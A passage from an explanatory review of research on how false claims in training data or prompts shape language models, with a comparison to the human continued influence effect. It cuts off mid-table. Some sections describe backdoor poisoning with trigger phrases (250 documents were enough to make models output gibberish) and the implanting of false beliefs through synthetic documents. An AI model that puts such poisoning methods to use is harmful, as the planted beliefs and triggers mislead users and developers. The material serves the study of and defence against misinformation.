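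The training also damaged the models in other ways, so some wrong answers may not reflect a specific belief. Models trained on false passages did much worse on a test of everyday reasoning. Early in training they could justify a false answer fluently, such as by claiming that helium has four protons, but later their explanations broke down into repeated fragments. Their false answers also carried over less well to Russian than those in Slocum and colleagues' experiment, and more replies matched neither the true answer nor the false one.

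Churina and colleagues report that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, which seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding on plausibility. Their evidence is a list of the questions that held up best and worst in each run, with no measure of how sure the models had been beforehand. Slocum and colleagues' finding is better supported, though neither study settles the matter.

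### Why 250 documents is not a threshold for belief

A much smaller number, 250 documents, often comes up in discussions of this subject. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and hundreds of random tokens. After training, the models wrote gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger and normal text otherwise.

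The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same number of documents worked for all of them. In web text generally, then, a bigger corpus does not automatically cancel the effect of a rare pattern.

A trigger phrase is unusually easy to learn, however. It appears in no other document, so no other text trains the model to continue it differently. "How much does diet soda raise insulin?" consists of common words that the model has learned to continue from many other texts. For a well-documented subject, a larger corpus also contains more text that contradicts the false claim, whereas additional clean text never contradicts the trigger.

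A model can produce gibberish just by switching from sense to nonsense, but to believe the soda figure it must link a food, a hormone and a number in a way that holds across many wordings. Souly and colleagues did not test any false belief, and they leave open whether behaviours more complex than the narrow subset they studied need more data. In their second experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened this effect. They did not test whether the planted behaviours would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

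### The doses compared

The table puts the experiments in common units. For Churina and colleagues, the figure is the amount of text about one fact at the point where preferences first shifted. The brand-comparison row gives the lowest dose in Graf and colleagues' small-model experiments, where instruction tuning later removed most of the effect. The last two rows assume soda posts of 50 tokens each.

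| Source of the dose | Text that carries the claim | Tokens per billion of training text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 10 passages, at most 20,000 tokens | At most 5,000 | A gain in probability that faded |
| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents, 420,000 tokens | 1,600 to 35,000 | Gibberish after a trigger |
| Alber and colleagues | About 520 to 1,750 articles, 0.3 to 1 million tokens | 10,000 | More harmful medical text |
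| Brand comparisons | 26,000 to 520,000 tokens | 10,000 | A shift of 3 to 11 points before tuning |
| Churina and colleagues | About 77 passages, up to 20,000 tokens | 19 million | First visible shift, with no correct text |
| Slocum and colleagues | 2,000 to 10,000 documents, 1 to 5 million tokens | About 500 million | Belief that often survived challenge |
| 200 soda posts in Olmo 3 | 10,000 tokens | 1.7 | Not tested |
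| The 8 posts likely to pass the filters | 400 tokens | 0.07 | Not tested |

No single factor predicts the effect. The number of exposures matters most when no other text addresses the same question, as with a trigger phrase. When other text does address it, the balance between the competing answers matters more. Timing also matters. Slocum and colleagues trained their models on the false claim last, while a forum post in pretraining is followed by trillions of tokens of further training, which can weaken its effect.

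One forum post with an obscure claim would therefore probably leave no lasting trace in a model of the sizes Chang and colleagues studied. A handful might leave one if they came close together in training, or if a quality filter repeated the pages containing them. If a few hundred differently worded posts gave the same figure, and almost no other text offered one, a large model could plausibly give that figure when asked directly. Even then, the belief would probably be shallow. The deep beliefs in these experiments came from thousands of varied documents that treated the claim as settled and drew out its consequences.

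For a well-documented subject such as vaccines and autism, a few false posts should make almost no difference to a model's plain answer. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, models gave the false answer less than a tenth of the time when one passage in ten was false, and a few posts would be a far smaller share of the web's text on vaccines. A false claim would need a large and sustained body of text behind it to change that answer, and some popular medical myths have one.

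## What is the continued influence effect, and do models show it within a conversation?

The continued influence effect is people's well-documented tendency to keep reasoning from a false claim after they have accepted its correction. For example, if a poster admits to inventing a figure about soda and insulin, readers may accept the admission and still plan their diets as if soda raised insulin. Models that read a claim and its correction in one prompt also make mistakes, but often different ones from people.

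### The warehouse fire

The best-known experiments are by Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*. They adapted a story that Wilkes and Leatherbarrow had used in 1988. Two earlier conference papers give detailed results for experiments of this design, which worked as follows:

1. Students read a series of short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. An early message suggests that a short circuit in a closet started it.
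2. The next message reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders.
3. Later messages describe oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, all of which paint and gas would explain.
4. A second message from the police investigator states that the closet was in fact empty.
5. The students write down what they remember, do an unrelated task for ten minutes and then answer questions. Ten questions ask for facts from the story. Ten others require an inference, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" The last two test whether the students noticed the correction.

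In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) varied when 64 students read the correction. The table gives the average number of answers per student that were consistent with careless storage of paint and gas, and the number of times students mentioned these materials as if they had been there.

| Group | Answers that fit careless storage | Mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|
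| Read that the closet was empty from the start | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Read the correction immediately after the claim | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Read the correction near the end | 3.5 | 2.7 |

More than 90 percent of the students in the two corrected groups remembered the correction, yet they gave about three times as many answers based on careless storage as the first group did. An immediate correction worked no better than a late one. This is evidence against the theory that people fail to revise conclusions they have drawn, because students who read the correction immediately had little time to draw any.

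*Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) describes a further experiment that added a group that never read a correction. These students gave 3.88 answers on average based on the paint and gas, compared with 3.40 in the corrected group, a difference that was not statistically significant. A third group read only that a shop across the street sold paint and gas. Most of them remembered this, but they gave just 1.13 such answers on average. Remembering the detail was therefore not enough to produce the effect; it also had to explain something in the story.

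When the researchers asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13 percent of all the students blamed the paint and gas. But 65 percent referred to these materials at least once without noting that the claim was false. The direct question alone would have missed most of the effect. Tests of belief depth in models include tasks that never mention the claim for the same reason.

### Why another cause helps more than a denial

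In a second experiment in the 1993 paper, some of the 81 students read a bare denial, and others read the same denial followed by evidence of arson: petrol-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums.

| What the students read | Answers based on paint and gas | Answers based on arson | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a denial | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
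| Paint and gas, then a denial and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Evidence of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The denial alone had almost no effect. With evidence of arson, students gave far fewer answers based on the paint and gas, although they still mentioned them about as often. The new cause changed how students explained the fire but did not remove the old detail from memory.

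Johnson and Seifert explain this by the gap that a denial leaves in the story. If the closet was empty, the reader no longer has a reason for the explosions and fumes, and may fall back on the only one the story offered. Mentioning arson gives the reader another explanation.

Another explanation is that people store the correction but fail to retrieve it when they need it. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* describes a related theory in which old and new information remain in memory together and compete. Forgetting the correction can't explain the results. Of the students who read only the denial, 95 percent remembered it, compared with 75 percent of those who also read about arson, yet the second group relied less on the false claim. But people might remember a correction when asked and still not think of it while explaining the fumes,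 so the two explanations are compatible.

A third account attributes the effect to familiarity. A correction that repeats a false claim makes the claim more familiar, and people may later mistake familiarity for truth. If this were the main cause, corrections that avoid repeating the claim should work better. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* found the opposite. The false detail was a minivan, and people referred to it less often when the correction named it. Providing an alternative also helped, cutting the average number of references across six questions from 1.29 to 0.72.

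The order of myth and fact seems to matter little. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* compared two ways of correcting false claims about cancer, with 1,046 participants in two experiments. One correction began with the false claim, and the other, the "truth sandwich", placed it between true statements. Both were highly effective, with no evidence that the sandwich worked better. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion from four experiments in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*.

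The advantage of giving an alternative cause is less certain than it appears from the 1993 table. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated the warehouse experiment online with 78 people. Corrections clearly reduced references to the paint and gas, with or without evidence of arson, but it was unclear from the data whether adding the evidence made a correction work better. Later papers cite a 2012 review by Lewandowsky and colleagues for the advice to give an explanation along with the denial, and a 2022 review by Ecker and colleagues for the continued influence effect itself.

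In the soda thread, the gap matters most to a reader who has used the figure to explain something, such as someone who blamed diet soda for a high insulin reading. "I made that up" takes away the explanation, while "I made that up, and a poor night's sleep can also raise insulin" offers another. The new explanation has to be true. The effect may also be weaker for claims that explain little. *Did he or didn't he?* combined three experiments on impressions of people and found no conclusive evidence that retracted claims continued to influence those impressions.

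### How much do corrections help on average?

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined the results of 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, corrections did not fully remove the influence of a false claim, but the remaining effect was small, with a correlation of −0.05.

Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, measured how much corrections reduce belief and found a moderate average effect, a correlation of 0.35. The effect was 0.48 for claims researchers had invented and only 0.14 for real-world misinformation. Correcting a claim people have heard for years, such as that vaccines cause autism, may therefore be harder than the warehouse experiments suggest. The soda figure would be new to most readers, like an invented claim.

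Researchers disagree about how to calculate the average effect of correcting false claims about science. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Chan and Albarracin found an effect of 0.11 standard deviations (d = 0.11) and concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were on average unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, object that this figure combines two different effects.

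Suppose people rate their belief in the soda figure at 30 out of 100 before they read the post, 70 afterwards and 50 after the correction. The correction lowered belief by 20 points but left it 20 points above where it began. The meta-analysis counted drops like the first as positive and remaining increases like the second as negative, so the average in this example would be zero, even though the correction undid half the increase.

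Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, separated the two effects in the same data. Corrections reduced belief by 0.48 standard deviations but left it 0.39 above its level without the misinformation. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend their method, partly because only 28 percent of the experiments measured both effects. But they put the reduction in belief at 0.39 and write that they never suggested corrections had no effect. Both sides accept that corrections partly work. The exact sizes are less reliable, since Simmons warns that the studies are too different for an average to mean much, and Chan and Albarracin found signs that researchers leave weak results unpublished.

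A stronger claim is that corrections backfire and make people believe the falsehood more. Chan and Albarracin use "backfiring" differently, for a negative value of their combined measure, which can occur even when a correction lowers belief. If belief in the soda figure fell from 70 to 60, the correction would count as 10 points and the remaining belief as −30, for an average of −10. Corrections reduce belief on average, which is evidence against backfire as a general rule, as is the success of corrections that repeat the false claim. Backfire may still happen in some conditions. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, cite work in which retractions sometimes backfired when people's attention was divided.

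### Credibility and repetition

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, or when the correction came after a delay. They worked better when the original source delivered them. The soda admission has the advantage of coming from the person who invented the figure, but it arrives eight months late, after other users have repeated the number.

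The corrector's reputation can also matter. In *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits*, people believed a correction more when it came from someone with expertise and integrity. *The Small Effect of Short User Corrections on Misinformation* (2025) found that replies from ordinary users had only small effects in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, with little evidence that a link to a fact-check helped.

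Repetition also makes a claim seem truer in the first place. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and usually explain it by saying that a familiar sentence takes less effort to read and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. Rani and colleagues note that even people who know the correct fact are vulnerable. Repeated text also affects models, but through a different process in which each copy in the training data adjusts the weights again.

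### When a model drops a correct answer with its support

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, came closest to testing a retraction within a conversation. They used ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. For example, A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority. The model correctly picks B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again.

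B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. In a second version of the task, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change. The researchers also adapted three existing tests, one on tracking events in a story and two on logic. The table shows how often the models answered correctly without writing out their reasoning.

| Task | Before the retraction | Afterwards, when the old answer is still right | Afterwards, when the answer should change |
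|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| Tracking events (bAbI) | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |

In the candidate task, the models often abandoned a correct answer after a retraction removed one of the two reasons for it, even though the other was still in the prompt. One cause may be that they misread the retraction, since in some of their written reasoning they appeared to treat the candidate who had lost priority as no longer eligible. A model that picked someone else after every retraction would do badly when the old answer was still right and much better when it wasn't, so the 93.1 percent is weak evidence that the models reconsidered the scores.

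The story task showed the reverse pattern, with models making more errors when the answer should have changed. This is closer to the human effect only if the models were repeating their old answers, but the accuracy figures do not show which wrong answers they gave.

Models differed widely. On the candidate task, Qwen3-14B kept the correct answer in 17 percent of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 91 percent. Both almost always changed the answer when they should have. Short written reasoning raised the average rate of keeping a correct answer from 46.7 to 74.5 percent. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised that rate by only 3.2 points on average across the four tasks. Fine-tuning on the candidate task raised it by 44.5 points on that task, but by only 2 to 6 points on the other three.

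In the soda example, a prompt might contain both the forum figure and a careful trial that found some effect on insulin. The poster's admission would discredit the figure but not the trial. A model that behaved as most did in the candidate task might then dismiss the trial's finding too.

### When other answers or false premises are in the prompt

People often correct others by giving a different answer rather than a retraction. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four open models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions and then showed them answers, without reasons, from six simulated peers. In the comparison condition, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

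| Change in the model's answer | Mixed peers | Unanimous peers |
|---|---|---|
| From correct to wrong (all six peers wrong) | 15.6% | 62.9% |
| From wrong to correct (all six peers correct) | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, because unanimous peers increased harmful changes by 47.3 points and helpful ones by 18.8. Part of this difference comes from the comparison condition, in which the correct answer already had the most support. That made harmful changes rarer and probably made helpful ones more common. With unanimous peers, the rates were closer, at 62.9 percent for harmful changes and 51.5 percent for helpful ones. The researchers add that questions a model first got wrong are probably harder, so a bare answer may not be enough to help.

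The averages also combine very different models. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers more than 95 percent of the time whether they were right or wrong, so it was about as easy to correct as to mislead. Gemma-2-9B mostly kept its answer, changing from correct to wrong in 18.4 percent of cases and from wrong to correct in 5.0 percent.

Labels such as "research director" had a smaller effect than agreement among peers. But as the number of labelled peers rose from one to five, models switched to the peers' answer about 30 percentage points more often when it was correct and 28 points more often when it was wrong. Asking a model to reconsider reduced harmful changes from 63.9 to 41.2 percent, but it also reduced helpful ones from 52.7 to 33.4 percent, so it did not help the model tell good advice from bad.

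In another experiment, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, added wrong equations to mathematics questions and did not retract them. They tested eight models on questions the models could already solve. Accuracy fell by 13 to 66 percent of its original level. When the researchers told the models to correct any misinformation, accuracy was still 10 to 72 percent below that level. GPT-4o mini did best, scoring 98.0 percent without the wrong equations, 85.6 percent with them and 88.2 percent with the added instruction.

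Feng and colleagues wrote corrections into the reasoning of three small Llama models at different points. A correct equation helped most in the first step and less in later ones. In the smallest model, a correction after the first tenth of the steps could leave accuracy lower than no correction at all. The researchers suggest that errors build up and become harder to undo. Johnson and Seifert used immediate corrections to try to rule out a similar editing problem in people, though they were correcting a story people had read, not the reader's own reasoning.

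The models in these three studies all date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small. Leading models may handle retractions much better, and targeted training can help. Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini to correct false equations in its first step, combined with the instruction, raised its accuracy to 95.7 percent.

### Is this the human effect?

None of the three experiments tests the human effect directly. In the candidate task, models mostly make a different error, giving up a conclusion that other evidence still supports. This is not the exact opposite of the human error, because the warehouse story leaves no good evidence for the paint and gas once the police withdraw the claim. Nobody gave the candidate task to people, so they might make the same mistake as the models. The peer experiment measures how models respond to disagreement, and the mathematics experiment measures how well they resist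 a false premise.

Researchers could test this more closely by giving models the warehouse story, or the soda thread, in four versions: without the claim, with the claim, with a denial, and with a denial plus another explanation. They would ask indirect questions, such as why a regular soda drinker might have high insulin, and check separately whether the model could report the correction. A model would show the human pattern if it reported the correction accurately but still used the claim in its explanations. Earlier results suggest the outcome would depend on where the claim came from. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models often abandoned a false claim from the prompt when challenged, but kept many of the claims they had learned from thousands of documents.

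### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A person who reads a claim and then its correction updates their memory after each, and may later recall the claim without the correction. A model can draw on both texts in a single prompt each time it produces a token, so if the correction doesn't affect its answer, the cause is how it uses the text rather than forgetting. The conversation also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a user who successfully corrects the soda figure changes the model's answers only in that conversation.

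Training differs even more from reading a story. It adjusts the weights over separate documents, often in shuffled order, so a model may train on a correction before it trains on the claim. The definition of the human effect requires that the person accept the correction, and training has no moment when a model does this. Training experiments are needed to find out whether corrections in the training data can still weaken a claim, because results from the warehouse fire story cannot show this.

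## Do corrections in the training data undo a false claim?

People can try to correct the soda figure before or after a model trains on it, by removing the false text, rebutting it or labeling it. Experiments have tested four possibilities.

| What happens in training | Example with the soda figure |
|---|---|
| The false text does not appear again | The model trains on further pages, none of which mention the figure |
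| Later text states the truth | After the forum posts, the model trains on articles explaining that researchers disagree |
| A warning accompanies the false text | Every copy of the post opens with a note that the figure is invented |
| A corrected version replaces the false text | Someone edits the posts before the model trains on them |

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested all of these except warnings, which Slocum and colleagues tested. Neither team compared all four on the same claim, so the results give only a rough ranking.

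### A guessing game about capital cities

A model may state the truth when someone asks for it and still make decisions that don't fit it. Tian and Rizoiu therefore measured both. They trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then used the models' answers to play a guessing game:

1. A board shows eight cities: a country's true capital, the false capital from training, and six others.
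2. The model, which does not see the board, answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities.
3. A fixed rule picks the city that best fits the seven answers.

The researchers chose the groups of cities so that the rule still gives the right city if one answer is wrong. A random pick would be right 12.5 percent of the time. Because the rule is fixed, the pick can change only if the answers change. The training text never mentioned the game.

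Researchers trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 false statements about each country's capital. Control models had the same training with true statements. When the researchers directly compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals, the false one was more probable 95.8 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. But the game ended on the false capital only 2.7 to 21.3 percent of the time, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the control models.

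Training on the false claim also caused other errors. Gemma-2-9B picked the right city in 61.7 percent of games, compared with 88.1 percent for its control, but choosing the false capital accounted for only 10.3 points of that 26.4-point drop. If some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the rule can select a third city.

A correct direct answer did not guarantee good decisions either, so a direct question is a weak test of whether a correction has worked. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital when asked directly in 15 of 33 cases, where a case is one country in one training run. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smallest model picked the false capital and its control picked the true one, and for 12 of the 18 such games with the second-smallest model.

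### Further training without the false text

Further training without the false statements did not remove them from the models' answers. Tian and Rizoiu continued training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on geography statements that left out the affected countries. The number of free-form answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165, with an increase in every run.

Single runs with other models gave similar results. After training on neutral text for four times as long as on the false claim, Qwen2.5-1.5B still gave the false capital in 13 of 24 answers, and SmolLM2-1.7B in 12 of 24. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were trained on new background text instead of repeated text, and Llama still stated the false capital in 11 of 12 sentences and Gemma in all 12.

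These results seem to conflict with the finding by Chang and colleagues that models gradually forget facts as they train on other text, but the main experiment used far less text. Its further training came to about two million tokens, half of what OLMo processes in a single training step, while Chang and colleagues estimated that complete forgetting takes billions of tokens or more. The neutral text was also unusual because it repeated 120 statements about geography, which may have preserved the models' ability to answer this type of question, including their recall of the false capitals. A claim from a rare forum post early in pretraining could still fade without any correction, but a short round of further training is unlikely to remove a claim that appeared a thousand times in a model's training data.

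A model can retain some of what it learned about a claim even after it stops giving that claim as an answer. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another. In 54 cases, the model later failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements. Yet the log probability of a sentence stating that fact retained a median of 69 percent of its initial gain. A model that stops giving the soda figure may therefore still assign it a higher probability than it did before training.

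### Teaching the true fact afterwards

Training on true statements worked much better for direct answers. Tian and Rizoiu tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B after two types of false training. One replaced the true capitals in the training text with false ones, and the other added false statements but kept the true ones. The correction stage lasted 2,048 updates in both experiments.

| How the false capitals entered training | Truth preferred after correction | Game accuracy before correction | Game accuracy after correction |
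|---|---|---|---|
| In place of the true ones | 96.4–100% | 81.1–93.5% | 10.8% |
| Beside the true ones | 98.8% | 88.8% | 82.7% |

After the replacement training, the misled models passed the direct test but played the game slightly worse than chance. Control models that went through the same correction scored 88.4 percent. The misled models had also played well before the correction, even though their training had contained only false capitals for these countries, so something about correcting them damaged their play.

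The corrected models had stopped giving informative answers to the yes-or-no questions, rather than returning to the false capital. In 696 of 825 games, they preferred the true capital in all five direct comparisons but the game still ended on a wrong city. Only 25 games ended on the false capital. The models answered "true" to 50.1 percent of the questions where that was correct and to 49.0 percent of those where it was not. Even when the true and false capitals were in the same group, so that either belief would lead to the same answer, they were right 39.1 percent of the time, compared with 86.1 percent for the corrected controls.

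This differs from the continued influence effect in humans, who keep using the false claim itself. The models could no longer use the restored fact in this task. Tian and Rizoiu do not identify the mechanism.

The researchers also trained both groups on neutral text for the same number of updates, to separate the effect of the correction from that of extra training. Relative to neutral training, correction lowered the misled models' game accuracy by 27.3, 67.3 and 72.4 points more than it lowered the controls' in the three runs. In the run with the 27.3-point difference, the published figures imply that neutral training also lowered the misled model's accuracy, to about 62 percent at most.

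The collapse may be specific to this set-up. The researchers began with nine combinations of three models and three types of fact: capitals, atomic numbers and abbreviations for US states. They excluded six because the models played the game too poorly even before training on falsehoods. In two of the other three, some control models also played badly after further training, so the researchers could not attribute the losses to the earlier falsehoods. The evidence for the collapse therefore comes from one small model, one type of fact and three runs, each with a different set of 11 countries.

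### Why it helped to keep the true statements

When the true statements had stayed in the training text, correction preserved most of the misled models' game accuracy, probably because these models had kept training on the right answers. The correction only had to shift the balance between two answers, whereas after the replacement training it had to reverse a complete set of false ones.

The replacement experiment was also especially disruptive because each false capital was the true capital of another country in the set. A model trained to call Berlin the capital of France was also trained to give Germany a different capital. Tian and Rizoiu caution that the experiments differed in other ways, including the neutral text and the numerical precision of the scores. They propose varying the presence of true statements, the pattern of false answers and the amount of false text one at a time.

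Even in the milder experiment, correction did not fully remove the effects of the false training. After correction, the typical gap in log probability between the true and false capitals was 4.5 to 5.1 in the misled models and 12.9 to 16.8 in the controls. When the researchers explicitly told the models to use the false capital, the misled models picked it in 125 of 165 games and the controls in 72, so the false answer was still easier to bring back. But half of the control conditions fell below the researchers' standard of 80 percent game accuracy after further training, which makes this experiment's game results less reliable.

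The milder experiment is more like the web, because a false claim about a well-documented subject usually appears alongside many accurate texts. In the vaccine example, later accurate text would reinforce what the model had already learned. Few accurate texts discuss the soda figure, but the replacement experiment doesn't match that case either, because nobody has systematically removed true statements about it.

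After a correction changed the models' direct answers, the change lasted through some further training. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were trained on 128,000 tokens that included the true capitals, then on 512,000 tokens that mentioned none of the affected countries. Afterwards, neither model gave a false capital on any of its 48 factual questions. Each result comes from one run, and 512,000 tokens is tiny compared with pretraining.

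### Reciting a fact and using it

The form of a correction also affects whether a model can use it. O'Neill and colleagues taught models invented facts, most of which contradicted common knowledge. They either repeated the same statement in two fixed formats or gave 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, consequences of the fact, and contrasts with the common belief it disputes.

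One invented fact was that a metal called zorvathine melts when it is cooled below −10°C. One test question was whether a zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, which is far colder. A lenient grader accepted any answer that stated the fact, while a strict grader required the conclusion that the container would melt. After training on repeated statements, models scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading, because they often recited the fact without applying it. Training on varied examples cut this gap to 3 or 4 points. Training for longer on repeated statements did not consistently help, but training on varied paraphrases did, even without worked applications.

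The form of later training also affected how well models remembered earlier facts. After training on all twenty facts, models correctly answered 46 percent of questions about earlier facts if every fact had been taught with varied examples, and 1 percent if every fact had been taught as a repeated statement. To separate the effects of earlier and later training, the researchers taught models one fact and then ten others, varying the form of each stage independently. Models correctly answered 44 to 48 percent of questions about the first fact when the ten later facts were taught with varied examples, but only 8 to 9 percent when they were taught as repeated statements. The form used to teach the first fact made no clear difference.

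O'Neill and colleagues did not correct false claims, but their results suggest that correcting many errors with repeated one-line statements could make a model worse at using facts it learned earlier, including previous corrections. Repetition may also have contributed to the collapse in the capital game, but it cannot be the full explanation, because the control models had the same correction and still played well.

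### Replacing false posts before training

Tian and Rizoiu also tested real misinformation from Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, which claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for a range of offences, and some of those people had only received cautions. Police had charged 24 people over fires they had allegedly lit deliberately.

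The researchers trained each model on the misleading posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text. The corrected versions replaced the false posts from the start, so this experiment tests whether corrections prevent a false belief, not whether they undo one. The misleading passages made up 1.8 percent of 256,000 training tokens. The researchers gave each model 12 prompts asking for summaries, opinions or public briefings about the fires. Each condition had three training runs and so produced 36 answers.

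| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers with a wrong number of people charged |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

Corrected posts prevented most of the false arrest claims, but models trained on them often got the number wrong, writing that police had charged 14 people. Models trained on neutral text made fewer errors of both types, so leaving the posts out worked at least as well as correcting them if the only aim is to avoid false statements about the fires. Unlike neutral text, corrected posts teach models something about the subject, but the models in this experiment learned the details poorly.

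The false story also appeared when the prompt did not mention arson. Ten of the 12 prompts left it out, and they produced 13 of the 15 arrest claims. Seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183, while others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a developer who searched the answers for "183" would miss more than half of the false claims.

The samples are very small. After false training, the number of arrest claims in the three runs was 5, 2 and 8 out of 12, and all the posts came from one family of claims. Tian and Rizoiu also name different models for the experiment, Qwen3.5 in the main text and Qwen2.5-1.5B in the appendix. The direction of the result is clearer than its size, and other models could respond differently.

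### Correcting the number or the story

To separate the two errors in the posts, the researchers wrote new passages that paired each number with each wording. They did three training runs for each combination and asked four questions per run, which gave 12 answers per combination.

| Number in the text | Legal action in the text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
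| 24 | Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 | Arrests for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 | Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 | Arrests for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The model learned the arrest story from the wording whether or not the number was right, so correcting only the number left the story almost unchanged. The same could happen if someone changed the soda figure from 23 to 5 percent, because the text would still include the claim that diet soda raises insulin. Even after training on fully accurate text, only one of the model's 12 answers was complete and accurate.

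A false claim can still affect decisions after a model mostly stops repeating its exact number. Tian and Rizoiu asked models trained on the original misleading posts how many people police had charged, and checked whether each reply was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true number, 24, is below both. Between an early checkpoint and the end of training, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but wrong results on the threshold checks rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Many replies had changed to 133, which is also above both thresholds.

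Wrong results were also common at the end of training on neutral text (68 out of 96) and on corrected posts (48). Some of the error therefore came from the models' tendency to guess large numbers. No model in any group gave the true number by the end.

Putting accurate information in the prompt helped more reliably. When the prompt explained the difference between the legal categories, all 12 answers from the models trained on the misleading posts left out the arrest claim, although three still gave a wrong number. This safeguard is useful when a model searches the web, but it does not change the model's weights.

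### Warnings attached to false text

A warning is the easiest correction to add to existing text, since a developer only has to put a label at the top. Slocum and colleagues tested such warnings on their synthetic documents. One was a general statement that the document was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. A longer one also summarised the story and named the untrue parts.

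Both warnings weakened belief in egregious claims, such as the false law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. More conspicuous wording did not help, even when the label described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The models could recognise the warning and identify the documents as false when asked, so poor reading comprehension does not explain the failure. The team published these results mainly as charts, without exact figures for most conditions.

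The training loss partly explains this. Like a hedge, a warning does not stop the model from learning to predict the claim that follows it. Ideally the model would learn to produce the claim only in documents with warnings, but in these experiments it also repeated the claim when answering ordinary questions.

General knowledge of synthetic document fine-tuning did not protect models either. The researchers first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about the method, then used the method to teach it false claims. The model adopted the claims just as readily.

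One approach did prevent the belief from forming. The researchers trained models on conversations that began with an instruction saying that a set of claims was false and that the model must pretend they were true. Tested without the instruction, the models did not believe the claims. The team suggests that the training changed how the models play a role but not their ordinary answers. Another possible reason is that the instruction already contained the false story, so the models had less to learn from the replies. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the longer warning also summarised the story and had little effect. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents, which are closer to what a model reads in pretraining.

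Warnings may work better if a model has first learned what they mean. Krasheninnikov and colleagues attached random tags to definitions and found that models learned less from new definitions when the tag had previously marked false ones. The protection was incomplete even in the first stage, when the questions and answers contradicted every definition with the unreliable tag. Those definitions still made the model slightly less accurate than it was with no definition.

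### Training a model to reject false claims

Developers can also use labelled falsehoods to train a model's replies. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, paired 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science with corrections by fact-checkers. They mixed these with 30,609 ordinary questions and true answers, and fine-tuned four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. This format trains the model to answer a false claim with its correction, whereas training on a labelled document teaches it to continue the false text.

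On average, the models rejected 76.0 percent of false claims that were not in the training data, up from 45.8 percent. The team also varied the share of corrected claims in Mistral-7B's training data.

| Share of corrected claims | False claims rejected | Score on a general knowledge exam (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
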